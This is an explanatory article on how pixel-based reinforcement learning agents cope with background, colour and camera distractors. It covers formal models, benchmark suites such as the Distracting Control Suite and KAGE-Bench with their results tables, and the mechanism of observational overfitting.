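# Visual distractors and background shifts in pixel-based reinforcement learning

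## What does a pixel-based agent learn from, and what counts as a distractor?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A pixel-based agent receives only images as input, so it must infer from them everything it needs to know about its body and surroundings, including positions and speeds. Such agents have learned to balance poles, walk and handle objects in simulation. Many of them fail when someone replaces the background, recolors the scene or moves the camera, even though the task and its physics stay the same. Researchers call these changes distractors, a term for any visible variation that affects neither the reward nor the task's physics, such as a video playing behind a robot.

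### The walker task, from joint angles to pixels

Much of the research uses a set of simulated movement tasks that Tassa, Doron and colleagues introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). One features a walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Its state is a list of 18 positions and velocities, from which a physics engine computes what happens next. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. After each action the simulator returns a reward between 0 and 1, which in the walking task depends on an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, which is the sum of its rewards, ranges from 0 to 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same software, a return of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but one below 800 is clearly sub-optimal.

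*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines the remaining terms, which are standard. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. During learning, later rewards usually count for less, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The scores that researchers report on these tasks are undiscounted sums of rewards.

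A pixel-based agent receives images instead of the 18 numbers. DrQ-v2, presented in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021), takes a stack of three consecutive colour frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. Three frames allow the network to infer velocity and acceleration, whereas a single frame of a leg in mid-air does not show which way the leg is swinging. The stack holds 63,504 values. The part of the network called the encoder compresses them into a short vector used for choosing actions. In the experiments reported in *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), that vector has 50 entries.

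Two more networks take the encoder's output vector as input. The actor, which is the policy, turns the vector into an action, and the critic estimates the Q-function. As the agent acts, it stores each experience (images, action, reward, next images) in a large replay buffer, from which training draws random batches. For each experience drawn, training moves the critic's estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for what came next. If the walker received a reward of 0.9 on a step, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for what came next is 80, the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1. DrQ-v2 adds up the rewards from several steps before adding the discounted estimate, and it trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counteract overestimation. A separate update shifts the actor towards actions for which the critic's estimate is high.

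In DrQ-v2, the actor and critic both use the encoder's output, but only the critic's error trains the encoder. So nothing in training labels which pixels belong to the walker. The encoder learns to preserve whatever helps predict reward on the training images, and if the sky is the same blue in all of them, the encoder has no example from which to learn that the sky is irrelevant.

### A hidden state in two parts

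In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) formalized distractors with the exogenous block Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the framework just described, with the condition that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Exogenous" means that part of what the camera records is outside the agent's influence. In their example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond in a park. Its camera records ducks, ripples, swaying trees and changing light, but only its position on the path matters for the task.

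The hidden state of such a world splits into a task part s and a noise part, written n here. In the version that Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) use in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, the reward depends on s and the action alone, and the dynamics factorise:

p(s′, n′ | s, n, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(n′ | n)

The first factor does not contain n, so the video cannot affect the walker. The second contains neither s nor a, so nothing the walker does can change the video. A rendering function q then turns the pair (s, n) into an image. The word "block" in the name refers to the assumption that no two hidden states can produce the same image. Each image therefore determines both s and n, so in principle there is a perfect encoder that recovers s and discards n. Luo and colleagues call it the oracle encoder.

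For the walker in front of a video, s is the list of 18 numbers and n can be as simple as a frame number that goes up by one at each step and restarts after the last frame. (In the suite of Stone and colleagues, the video plays backwards after reaching its end, so n must also record the direction of play.) An algorithm that cannot filter out the video may treat each combination of posture and frame as something new. With 1,000 distinct postures and an 80-frame video, it would have 80,000 hidden states to learn about, 80 times as many as the task requires. Efroni and colleagues proved that, where the task part behaves almost deterministically, an algorithm can learn from an amount of data that depends on the number of task states and not directly on the number of noise states.

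Moving ducks are harder to deal with than camera grain. Grain is new at every step and has no pattern over time, whereas each duck continues from its last position, so its movement is predictable. A method that learns by modelling how its observations change over time will therefore model the ducks too.

Something counts as noise only if it doesn't affect the reward and the agent's actions don't affect it. In the suite's reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target placed at random. The arm cannot move the target, but the target's position determines the reward, so it belongs to s. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, suspect that many methods do badly on this task because they favour the parts of the scene that respond to actions. Stone and colleagues made the floor partly or wholly transparent in most of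 their tasks so that the video would show through, but left it opaque for the walker because the floor matters to that task. Footprints in sand would fall outside the formal definition of noise because the agent's own actions make them, even though they might never affect the reward.

### A change of picture as a change of policy

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) proved in *KAGE-Bench* that, for a simple class of agents, changing the background after training has exactly the same effect as changing the policy. Their benchmark is a two-dimensional platform game in which each visual feature can vary independently, and the theorem justifies attributing a drop in performance to the feature they changed.

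Let ξ stand for a setting of the renderer: the background, colours, lighting and so on. Write O_ξ(o | s) for the probability that this renderer produces image o when the hidden state is s. The agent's policy π(a | o) responds to images. Averaging it over the images that a state can produce gives a policy on hidden states, which the authors call the induced state policy:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

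The theorem has three parts. In state s, the agent behind renderer ξ takes each action a with probability π_ξ(a | s). Its sequence of states and actions has the same distribution as that of an agent that sees the state directly and follows π_ξ. The two agents therefore have equal expected returns. The proof uses the fact that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An image can therefore affect the future only through the action the agent takes, so we can average over the possible images.

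In an example with one state and two actions, a walker in mid-stride can step for a reward of 0.9 or hold still for a reward of 0.3. Both actions return it to the same state. That state can be rendered with either a dark or a bright backdrop. The trained agent steps with probability 0.95 when the backdrop is dark and 0.25 when it is bright.

- The training renderer shows only the dark backdrop. The induced policy steps with probability 0.95, and the expected reward per step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87.
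- The test renderer picks the dark backdrop 20% of the time and the bright one 80% of the time, afresh at each step. The induced policy steps with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.39, and the expected reward per step is 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.3 = 0.534.

Over 1,000 steps, the return falls from 870 to 534. An agent that read the state directly and stepped 39% of the time would also collect 534. The drop of 336 is the generalization gap, which is performance under the training visuals minus that under the test visuals. The gap would be zero if the agent responded to both backdrops the same way.

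However, Cherepanov and colleagues point out that an agent can also have a small gap because it fails under both sets of visuals, so they record both its return and whether it completed the level.

The theorem covers reactive policies, which respond only to the current image, and assumes that each image depends only on the current state. The agent in their main experiments fits this description because it receives one frame at a time, but the walker's agent receives three. If a video is playing, the backdrop at one step also largely determines the backdrop at the next, so the walker's agent makes mistakes in runs that no policy on s alone would reproduce. The equality holds again if the hidden state includes the last few task states and the noise. The induced policy then depends on the noise as well, but a purely visual change can still do harm only by changing what the agent does.

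### Two ways to run the test

Researchers expose agents to distractors in two ways. In a zero-shot test, the agent trains only on clean images and then faces changed images without further learning. In training with distractors, the agent learns with distractors present, and the test uses either the same ones or new ones. Stone and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment in 2021, and both remain in use.

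Park, Noh and colleagues (2026) used the zero-shot regime in *VIGOR*, training agents in clean environments and testing them under seven kinds of unseen visual change. "Clean" here describes the environment, not necessarily the network's input, since their method augments the training images by blending other pictures into them. Freed and colleagues used the other regime, training agents for 500,000 steps amid moving backgrounds, shifting colours and a drifting camera, then testing them with background videos held back from training.

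Two methods, DreamerV3 and HRSSM, appear in both studies. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a world model, a simulator that predicts future internal states and rewards, and trains inside it. HRSSM is a world-model method designed to cope with distractors. In the zero-shot tests of Park and colleagues, DreamerV3 averages 635 and HRSSM 663, a gap of 28 points. In the experiments of Freed and colleagues, a small version of DreamerV3 averages 277 and HRSSM 599, a gap of 322 points, although five of the six tasks are the same in both studies.

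Both pairs of figures are valid, but they measure different things. A zero-shot score measures how much skill an agent trained without distractors keeps when the scenery changes. A score from training with distractors measures whether the agent can learn to walk at all while most of the pixels are changing for reasons unrelated to the task, so a low score may mean that it never learned. The distractors also differ, since Park and colleagues average over separate kinds of change, whereas the agents of Freed and colleagues face several at once. A method that scores 650 in a zero-shot test has therefore not beaten one that scores 600 after training with distractors, and comparisons between methods are only safe within one regime and one set-up.

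Even within the second regime, what a test measures depends on which distractors it uses. Luo and colleagues distinguish between testing with noise from the same source as in training, which measures whether the agent coped with that noise, and testing with new videos, which also measures whether it learned to disregard videos in general. An agent that had memorised the training videos would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

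### Where the clean division breaks down

The formal setup assumes that every image reveals the task state, but real distractors can violate this assumption. Freed and colleagues note that limited resolution, or a background or camera whose motion overlaps with the agent's movement, can obscure the agent's state. For example, when a dark shape passes behind a dark leg, the leg's position may be impossible to read for a few frames, even though the shape has no effect on the physics. They therefore use histories of everything the agent has observed and done so far instead of single images. They treat two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards and the same future, an idea known as bisimulation.

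Camera changes raise the same difficulty in a stronger form, because extreme ones remove relevant detail instead of adding irrelevant detail. At full difficulty, the suite of Stone and colleagues lets the camera rotate up to 90 degrees around the scene and move back to two and a half times its normal distance. At that distance, the walker covers about a sixth of its usual area in the image. After a 90-degree rotation, the camera looks along the plane in which the walker moves, and the swing of the legs, which is most of what the agent needs, almost disappears. The standard benchmark settings are much milder, at 9 or 18 degrees.

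The induced-policy theorem still applies when this happens, since it does not require images to reveal the state, but the meaning of the gap changes. Suppose that two postures, left leg forward and right leg forward, look identical from the new angle and occur equally often. Each requires a different action, and the agent earns 0.9 per step for the right one and 0.3 for the wrong one. An agent that responds only to the current image must act the same way in both postures, so it averages 0.6 per step however well it has learned. Over an episode, it loses 300 of a possible 900 points. Ignoring the background cannot recover them, though remembering earlier frames might.

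Stone and colleagues included a "blind" control condition, in which the camera faces away from the scene and the image contains nothing relevant to the task. The agent's return in this condition shows how much it can earn without useful visual input, and scores under heavy distraction mean little until they are compared with that baseline. Between this condition and a harmless background change, the agent loses return partly because it fails to ignore something irrelevant and partly because the image no longer contains information it needs. Park and colleagues designed their method for changes in appearance, and they report that it still has difficulty with unseen camera rotations.

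## How much do agents lose when the background, colours and camera angle change?

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) put videos of real traffic behind 16 Atari games. They thought the usual simulators were too simple to show whether an agent could cope with real images, since some of these games have less than 100 kilobytes of code. Most of the games they chose have black backgrounds, so they could replace each black pixel with the pixel in the same position in a driving video. They used the same 840 videos for training and testing, so the agents were never tested on new ones.

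In some games the agents failed completely, while in others they lost only a little. In four of the games, Zhang and colleagues also tried a background of random noise that changed with every frame. Scores were highest with the black background, lower with noise and lowest with video. In Amidar, a maze game, two of the algorithms did almost as well with noise as with black but scored far lower with video. The agents therefore coped worse with a background that moved predictably than with one that flickered at random.

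They also replaced the floor under four simulated robots with the same videos, and the agents lost very little. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the entire image with random noise, and two of the algorithms still learned policies as good as before. The agents had found a pattern of movement that earned reward without using the camera, so changing the picture had little effect, and the small loss with the video floor was not evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues left the robot tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended the pure-noise test as a check for others.

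### The Distracting Control Suite

The 2021 suite from Stone and colleagues covers more kinds of change and lets researchers set the strength of each. It uses six DeepMind Control tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a two-legged cheetah, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with an arm, and walking. The software changes the background, colours and camera position just before rendering each image, without changing the physics.

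The backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a collection of short videos for computer vision research. At the start of each episode, the software picks one of the first b videos, where b is at most 60, and a random frame within it. A larger b makes the task harder because the agent sees more scenes.

A scale β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the colour changes. If an object's original value in one colour channel is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the software draws its starting value uniformly from the range

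x − β to x + β

With β = 0.1, a channel that was 0.5 starts somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The colour can then drift during the episode. At each step the software adds a normally distributed random number with standard deviation 0.03β and keeps the colour within the original range.

The camera has a scale of its own. It can move sideways around the scene, move up, and roll about its line of sight, each by an angle of at most

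πβ/2

which is 90 degrees when β = 1. If its normal distance from the scene is r, the new distance lies between

r(1 − 0.5β) and r(1 + 1.5β)

At β = 0.2 the camera is therefore between 0.9 and 1.3 times its usual distance away.

All three distractors have a static and a dynamic mode. In static mode, the software picks a video frame, colours and a camera position at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed. In dynamic mode, the video plays, the colours drift and the camera moves at a velocity that changes randomly within limits.

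Stone and colleagues defined two standard settings that combine all three distractors. The easy setting uses four videos and β = 0.1 for colour and camera, and the medium setting uses eight videos and β = 0.2. The blind control described earlier uses the same values as the medium setting.

They tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which has an actor and a critic like the walker's agent described earlier, and QT-Opt, which has no actor and searches for the action that its critic rates highest. They ran each algorithm on its own, with RAD (which crops each training image at random) and with DrQ (which averages the critic's estimates over two random crops). Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, and most results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. On clean images, cropping raised SAC's average return from 265 to 836 with RAD, and QT-Opt's from 372 to 820.

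### Clean training, then a changed picture

Stone and colleagues trained the agents without distractors, then tested them with one kind at a time. The best agents lost half their return at a camera scale of 0.2 and at a colour scale of 0.6. For backgrounds, the researchers blended a video into the original sky in varying proportions, and the agents lost half their return before the video made up a tenth of the mixture.

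Giving the video a weight of 0.1 changes the sky very little. If a sky pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and the video pixel in the same place is white, with a brightness of 1, the blend is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. No sky pixel can shift by more than 0.1 at this weight, and a person would see the normal sky with a faint picture over it. At a colour scale of 0.6, an object's colour can change almost beyond recognition. The two scales are not directly comparable, though, because a video adds edges and texture across much of the image, whereas recolouring an object leaves its outline where it was.

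In this experiment, the agents lost about as much performance with a still distractor as with a moving one. SAC handled new colours better than QT-Opt did.

### Practice with one distractor at a time

Stone and colleagues also trained agents with each kind of distractor separately, which helped most with backgrounds. When four or eight moving videos completely replaced the sky, agents that used cropping kept between 63% and 87% of their clean return. Agents trained on clean images had lost half of theirs even when the video was only faintly visible.

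The benefit only partly carried over to new videos. Stone and colleagues varied the number of training videos and tested the agents on those videos and on 30 others. With more training videos, returns on those videos fell because the agents had to handle more scenes in the same number of steps. Returns on the unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off, so adding more videos of the same sort was not enough to teach these agents to ignore video in general.

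Training with altered camera positions helped less. At a scale of 0.2, the agents with cropping kept 55% to 61% of their clean return when the camera stayed still during an episode and 45% to 54% when it moved. The best clean-trained agents had kept about half. Training with colour changes hardly helped, but the agents had less to gain there because moderate colour changes had done them little harm.

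Background motion helped. With four background videos, SAC with RAD kept 75% of its clean return when the videos played, but only 41% when each episode showed a single still frame. Stone and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from variety, since the background changes with every frame when a video plays but only between episodes when it is still.

### All three at once

The standard settings combine the three distractors, in training as well as in the test. The table gives average returns over the six tasks.

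| Agent | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC+RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC+DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt+DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

The return of SAC with RAD, the best agent on clean images, falls from 836 to 270 in the easy dynamic setting and to 89 in the medium one. Stone and colleagues report that agents in the medium dynamic setting barely outperform the blind control, so an agent could earn most of that remaining return without seeing the task. Cropping adds 571 points to SAC's return on clean images but only 3 in the medium dynamic setting.

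Distractions also change how the agents rank, in a way that results on clean images don't predict. SAC and QT-Opt perform about equally on clean images with cropping, but QT-Opt is ahead in all four distracting settings when both use RAD.

These losses are larger than the separate effects of the three distractors would suggest. Suppose that each distractor removed a fixed share of the return, whatever else was going on in the image. The share left with all three present would then be the product of the shares left with each one alone. For QT-Opt with RAD in the easy dynamic setting, those shares are 0.80 for the camera, 0.97 for colour and 0.87 for the background:

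0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68

The agent should therefore have kept 68% of its clean return of 820, or about 554 points, but it kept only 42%, or 343 points. The next table makes the same comparison for both agents with RAD in every setting, with each figure given as a share of the clean return.

| Agent | Setting | Camera alone | Colour alone | Background alone | Product | Measured with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
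| SAC+RAD | Easy, static | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SAC+RAD | Easy, dynamic | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| SAC+RAD | Medium, static | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SAC+RAD | Medium, dynamic | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | Easy, static | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | Easy, dynamic | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | Medium, static | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
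| QT-Opt+RAD | Medium, dynamic | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The measured share is below the product in every row, including for the agents with DrQ. In static mode the shortfall is sometimes small enough to be due to chance, as in the first row, but in dynamic mode it is always large. Stone and colleagues did not establish the cause. It may be that the agents had the same 500,000 steps to learn whether they faced one kind of distractor or three, even though three kinds produce far more combinations of background, colour and viewpoint than one kind alone. Whatever the cause, tests that change one thing at a time are likely to overstate how well these agents would do where several things change together, as they do outside a simulator.

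The averages also leave out large differences between tasks. In the easy setting, QT-Opt with RAD scores 711 on the finger task when the distractors are still and 393 when they move. On the reacher task, it scores higher with moving distractors (428) than with still ones (181). Results are worst overall on the cheetah and walker tasks.

Five training runs are a small sample for results that vary this much. SAC with RAD averages 762 on the clean walker task with a standard error of 184, which is roughly what four runs near 950 and one near 25 would produce. In the easy dynamic setting it averages 249 with a standard error of 138, so those runs must also have differed widely. The fall from 836 to 270 across all six tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of 20 or 30 points between agents may well be.

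All of these agents date from 2021 or earlier, and Stone and colleagues did not retune them for distractors. Later methods score far higher. The one that Freed and colleagues introduced in 2026 averages 701 in the easy dynamic setting, more than twice the best figure in the table, and was tested on unseen videos. The 2021 results are still useful for measuring how distractors affect a standard agent whose only defence is random cropping.

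### Two suites for zero-shot tests

Many later results rest on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang (2020) introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*. It tests agents on four sets of changed images, none of which moves the camera. Two sets, "color_easy" and "color_hard", randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body. In "video_easy" a video replaces only the sky, and in "video_hard" it replaces the floor as well. The five tasks are walking, standing, the cart and pole, the ball in a cup, and the finger. On the walking task, SAC with random cropping scores 636 on color_easy, 400 on color_hard, 606 on video_easy and 56 on video_hard. Video_hard may remove useful information as well as add distraction, since the agent can no longer see the ground under the walker's feet. But the missing floor cannot explain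 the whole drop, because Hansen and Wang's own method scores 381 on the same images. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) left out color_easy in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* because they considered it solved.

The two suites suggest different amounts of harm from a video in the sky. SAC with cropping still scores an average of 521 across Hansen and Wang's five tasks when a video replaces the whole sky, whereas a faint trace of video was enough to halve the return in Stone and colleagues' experiments. The tasks, networks and scenery all differ. Stone and colleagues made the floor see-through in four of their six tasks, so the videos fill more of the image. The loss from background video therefore depends a good deal on how much of the picture the video covers.

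In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that both suites were too narrow, because researchers were competing on a few simple simulated bodies and their methods could come to fit the benchmark instead of the problem. Their suite has five families of tasks: moving simulated robots, handling objects on a table, manipulating objects with a many-jointed hand, driving a car and navigating a building. The last two use a first-person camera, so the agent's body is not in the middle of the picture. The tests are zero-shot and come at several levels of difficulty. In the table-top tasks, for example, the easy level changes the look of the background, a harder one adds moving lights and a recoloured robot arm, and the most extreme plays a video behind the scene. Yuan and colleagues ran eight algorithms under a common framework and found that none did best throughout. Different algorithms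 led in driving, in indoor navigation and under large camera changes.

RL-ViGen covers changes in appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout and the robot's body. Only the first three can count as distractors. The other two, such as when an agent trained on a highway meets a roundabout or one trained on one robot arm moves to another, alter the task's dynamics as well as its images, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. All the algorithms did poorly on both kinds of change, but those failures are weak evidence about whether an agent can ignore scenery. In the zero-shot tests described earlier, Park and colleagues followed the suite's procedure but used only visual changes, on six DeepMind Control tasks and four table-top ones.

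## Which single changes do the most damage, and why does the agent use the background at all?

A test that changes the background, colours and camera together cannot show which change did the damage. Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench to separate such changes. It is the platform game described earlier, in which a character runs to the right over uneven ground.

### One setting at a time

An episode lasts 500 steps. At each step the agent receives a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and presses any combination of three buttons (left, right and jump). It earns 0.2 for each pixel of new ground and loses 0.1 for every step, 10 for every jump and 5 for every step without horizontal progress. Returns are therefore on a different scale from those of the DeepMind Control tasks. A character that covers 500 pixels earns 100 and loses 50 for the time, so the best agents' return of about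 −10 allows for roughly six jumps. An episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490 pixels, and because it moves about one pixel per step, it can waste only about ten steps.

The agent learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses only the agent's latest experience, without a replay buffer. After a pilot study with the same algorithm, Cherepanov and colleagues chose 34 pairs of training and test visuals, including some that had caused severe losses and others that had caused mild ones. The training and test visuals in each pair differ in one setting. For every pair, they trained ten agents with different random seeds for 25 million steps each and tested them at intervals on both sets of visuals. They took each agent's best success rate at any checkpoint, separately for the training and test visuals, and averaged these over the ten agents.

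| What changes | Pairs | Success, training visuals | Success, test visuals | Relative loss of success | Relative loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the platforms (layout) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
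| Added figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| The character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The filters change properties such as brightness, contrast and hue, and the lighting effects add spotlights. The added figures are extra characters and moving shapes. Cherepanov and colleagues call these "distractors", using the word more narrowly than usual.

### Agents that had only seen black

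The average for backgrounds hides a split between two groups of agents.

| Background in training | Background in the test | Relative loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 98.9% |
| Black | Any of 128 pictures | 93.3% |
| Black | Purple | 92.2% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 18.8% |
| One picture | A different picture | 9.6% |
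| Three pictures | A different picture | −1.3% |

Three further pairs, with a skeleton as the character, gave similar results. Agents lost 99.0% of their success when the background changed from black to purple and 8.3% when it changed from one picture to another, but gained 1.0% when it changed from three pictures to a new one. The overall loss was 53.3%, but agents trained on black lost 96% on average and the others lost 7%.

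Two of the rows use the same test colours: purple, lime and indigo. On these colours, agents trained on black lost almost all of their performance, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost less than a fifth. The damage therefore depended mostly on what the agents had seen in training. Training with even one background picture helped a great deal, perhaps because the picture scrolls by default as the character runs, so the pixels behind the character keep changing. Similarly, Stone and colleagues found that agents learned more from moving background videos than from still frames.

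The effects of added figures vary just as widely. Characters standing in the level had almost no effect on the agent's performance (drops of 0% and 1.4%). Characters that stayed on screen with the agent reduced performance by 14.4% when their looks varied and by 31.4% when they were all skeletons like the agent's own character. When the agent controlled a teal circle, indigo circles reduced performance by 42.4%, and seven shapes identical to its own reduced it by 92.0%. This last test may also remove information, because it may be hard to tell from a single frame which circle the agent controls.

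### Small losses of return, large losses of success

Two of the pairs have nearly the same generalization gap in return but very different drops in success, so returns alone don't show which change is more harmful. Swapping one background picture for another lowers the return by 170 points and the agent's success by 9.6%. Turning cyan platforms red lowers the return by 161 points and the agent's success by 62.8%.

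The mismatch between return and success arises because return combines progress with penalties for jumping and standing still, whereas success depends on a strict threshold. An agent that hesitates a few times can lose little distance and still fail. With random colour jitter, the average distance rose from 407 to 421 pixels while the success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.07. Distance therefore understates how often agents fail to finish, even though they move better than the success rate suggests. In some of these pairs, about three in ten agents never learn the task, which also lowers the averages under the training visuals.

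Success rate can also be misleading. Cherepanov and colleagues tried a fixed policy that presses right and jump at every step, and it succeeded 59% of the time without using the image. Its return was about −5,000 because every jump was penalized. Random button presses never succeeded and returned about −3,900. On filtered images, trained agents finish the level much less often than the fixed policy that ignores the image. Their task was harder because they had learned to jump only when necessary, and their average return of −652 is still far better. But their low success rate shows that they responded to the altered images in harmful ways, when ignoring the images would often have let them finish the level.

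### How far to trust the ranking

Cherepanov and colleagues warn that the ranking of the factors is specific to this game and this kind of agent. The game has no changes of camera angle or perspective, and the result for platform colour comes from a single pair. They also chose the pairs after seeing how the same algorithm performed on them, so a different choice could have changed the averages.

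The strength of the changes matters too. Five of the nine filters were set to the end of the illustrated range. The contrast filter, for example, multiplies each value's distance from mid-grey by 128, which forces nearly every colour channel to its minimum or maximum. A hue shift of 180 degrees turns cyan platforms red, as in the platform test, but also recolours everything else. It leaves a success rate of 0.01, compared with 0.32 when only the platforms change. Filters may come first in the table partly because a single filter setting can change every object.

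Taking the best checkpoint probably makes the performance losses look smaller than they would be in use, because in a true zero-shot test nobody can choose when to stop training by looking at results on the unseen images. Cherepanov and colleagues chose this measure to find out how much transfer was possible at any stage of training.

### What happened when the researchers added remedies

Cherepanov and colleagues then tried several published remedies on eight of the hardest pairs. One combined PPO with RAD-style data augmentation, which covered a random patch of each training image with a random colour. All the agents now mastered the game under the training visuals, and test success improved in seven of the eight pairs, though often not by much. It rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven look-alikes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four spotlights and from 0.01 to 0.03 with the hue shift. With red platforms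 it fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Training with the patches may have made the agents rely even more on cyan, since the platforms stayed cyan wherever a patch did not cover them.

The other remedies failed even under the training visuals. Agents trained with random cropping and resizing, DrQ, CURL (a contrastive method) or SVEA (the augmentation method from Hansen, Su and Wang's 2021 paper) succeeded about 1% of the time. Cherepanov and colleagues blame augmentations that move or resize the picture. The agent has to judge its distance from a cliff and time its jump, but these augmentations change positions on the screen and sometimes cut the character out of the image.

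PPO learned with coloured patches but not with cropping, which supports this explanation. The other three methods provide weaker evidence because they learn from a replay buffer and ran in different software, so something other than the cropping could have stopped them from learning. Since none of them learned the game, their results cannot show whether contrastive learning protects an agent from a new background.

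### An earlier test with a different ranking

Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, had already changed one factor at a time in DeepMind Control tasks. They gave the simulated robots new floor textures, landscape photographs as backgrounds, new body colours, and small changes of lighting and camera position. Agents trained on the original visuals and then faced 100 random variants of each kind. Averaged over six tasks, an agent trained with random cropping lost the following shares of its original return:

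- 14% with new lighting
- 42% with a moved camera
- 46% with a new body colour
- 75% with a new floor
- 79% with a new background
- 93% with everything changed at once

Backgrounds do severe damage here, as they do to the KAGE-Bench agents trained on black backgrounds, but lighting does not. The two studies differ on lighting partly because Grigsby and Qi limited their changes to keep the important parts of the scene visible, and partly because of how performance is measured. Lighting effects in KAGE-Bench reduce distance by 21%, which is not far from the 14% here, and only the success rate collapses. Neither study shows that lighting is generally harmless or generally dangerous.

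Grigsby and Qi also tried augmentations that randomly recolour the training images. In a ball-in-cup task, an agent trained with cropping alone kept 16% of its return on new floors, while agents trained with recolouring kept 98% or more. With new backgrounds, the agents trained with recolouring kept only 53% to 61%. A landscape photograph adds shapes as well as colours, so training on recoloured images covers only part of the change.

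### How irrelevant pixels come to affect the agent's actions

As with the walker's unchanging blue sky, reward alone does not determine which pixels the encoder uses. An encoder that responds to the clouds gets the same reward as one that responds to the character if both lead to the same actions on every training image.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent playing the video game Sonic the Hedgehog used the wrong pixels. It trained on 47 levels in which it earned reward by moving to the right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced its choices highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, clouds and background textures. These features predicted progress during training because the timer ran on and the scenery slid backwards as the character advanced. An agent that could see only the scoreboard reached the same training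 reward as one that saw the whole screen.

The researchers then blacked out the scoreboard during training. The average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was about 40. The gain was only about 10%, so the scoreboard accounts for a small part of the agents' poor performance on new levels, and the agents could still use the clouds.

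Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. They describe an image as a combination of two parts,

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the hidden state, f produces features that look the same in every level, g_θ produces features whose appearance depends on the level θ, and h puts the two together. Both parts carry information about the state, so either can guide the agent in a level it knows. Only f remains reliable in a new one.

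A simplified version of their linear example shows how learning comes to depend on both. Suppose that the state is one number s, that the best action is −s, and that the agent sees two numbers, s and θs. In the only training level θ = 1, so the two numbers are identical. The agent's action is a weighted sum:

a = k₁ · s + k₂ · θs

Any weights that add up to −1 are perfect in this level. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so here it changes both weights equally. Starting from zero, it ends at k₁ = k₂ = −0.5. In a new level with θ = −1, the action is −0.5s + 0.5s = 0, so the agent does nothing. If training had included both levels, only k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0 would have worked in both, and the agent would have learned to ignore the second number.

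Song and colleagues proved that in a one-step version of the problem with a single training level, gradient descent cannot remove the unwanted part, so a generalization gap must exist. In longer simulated problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, and an image with a large background has many of these.

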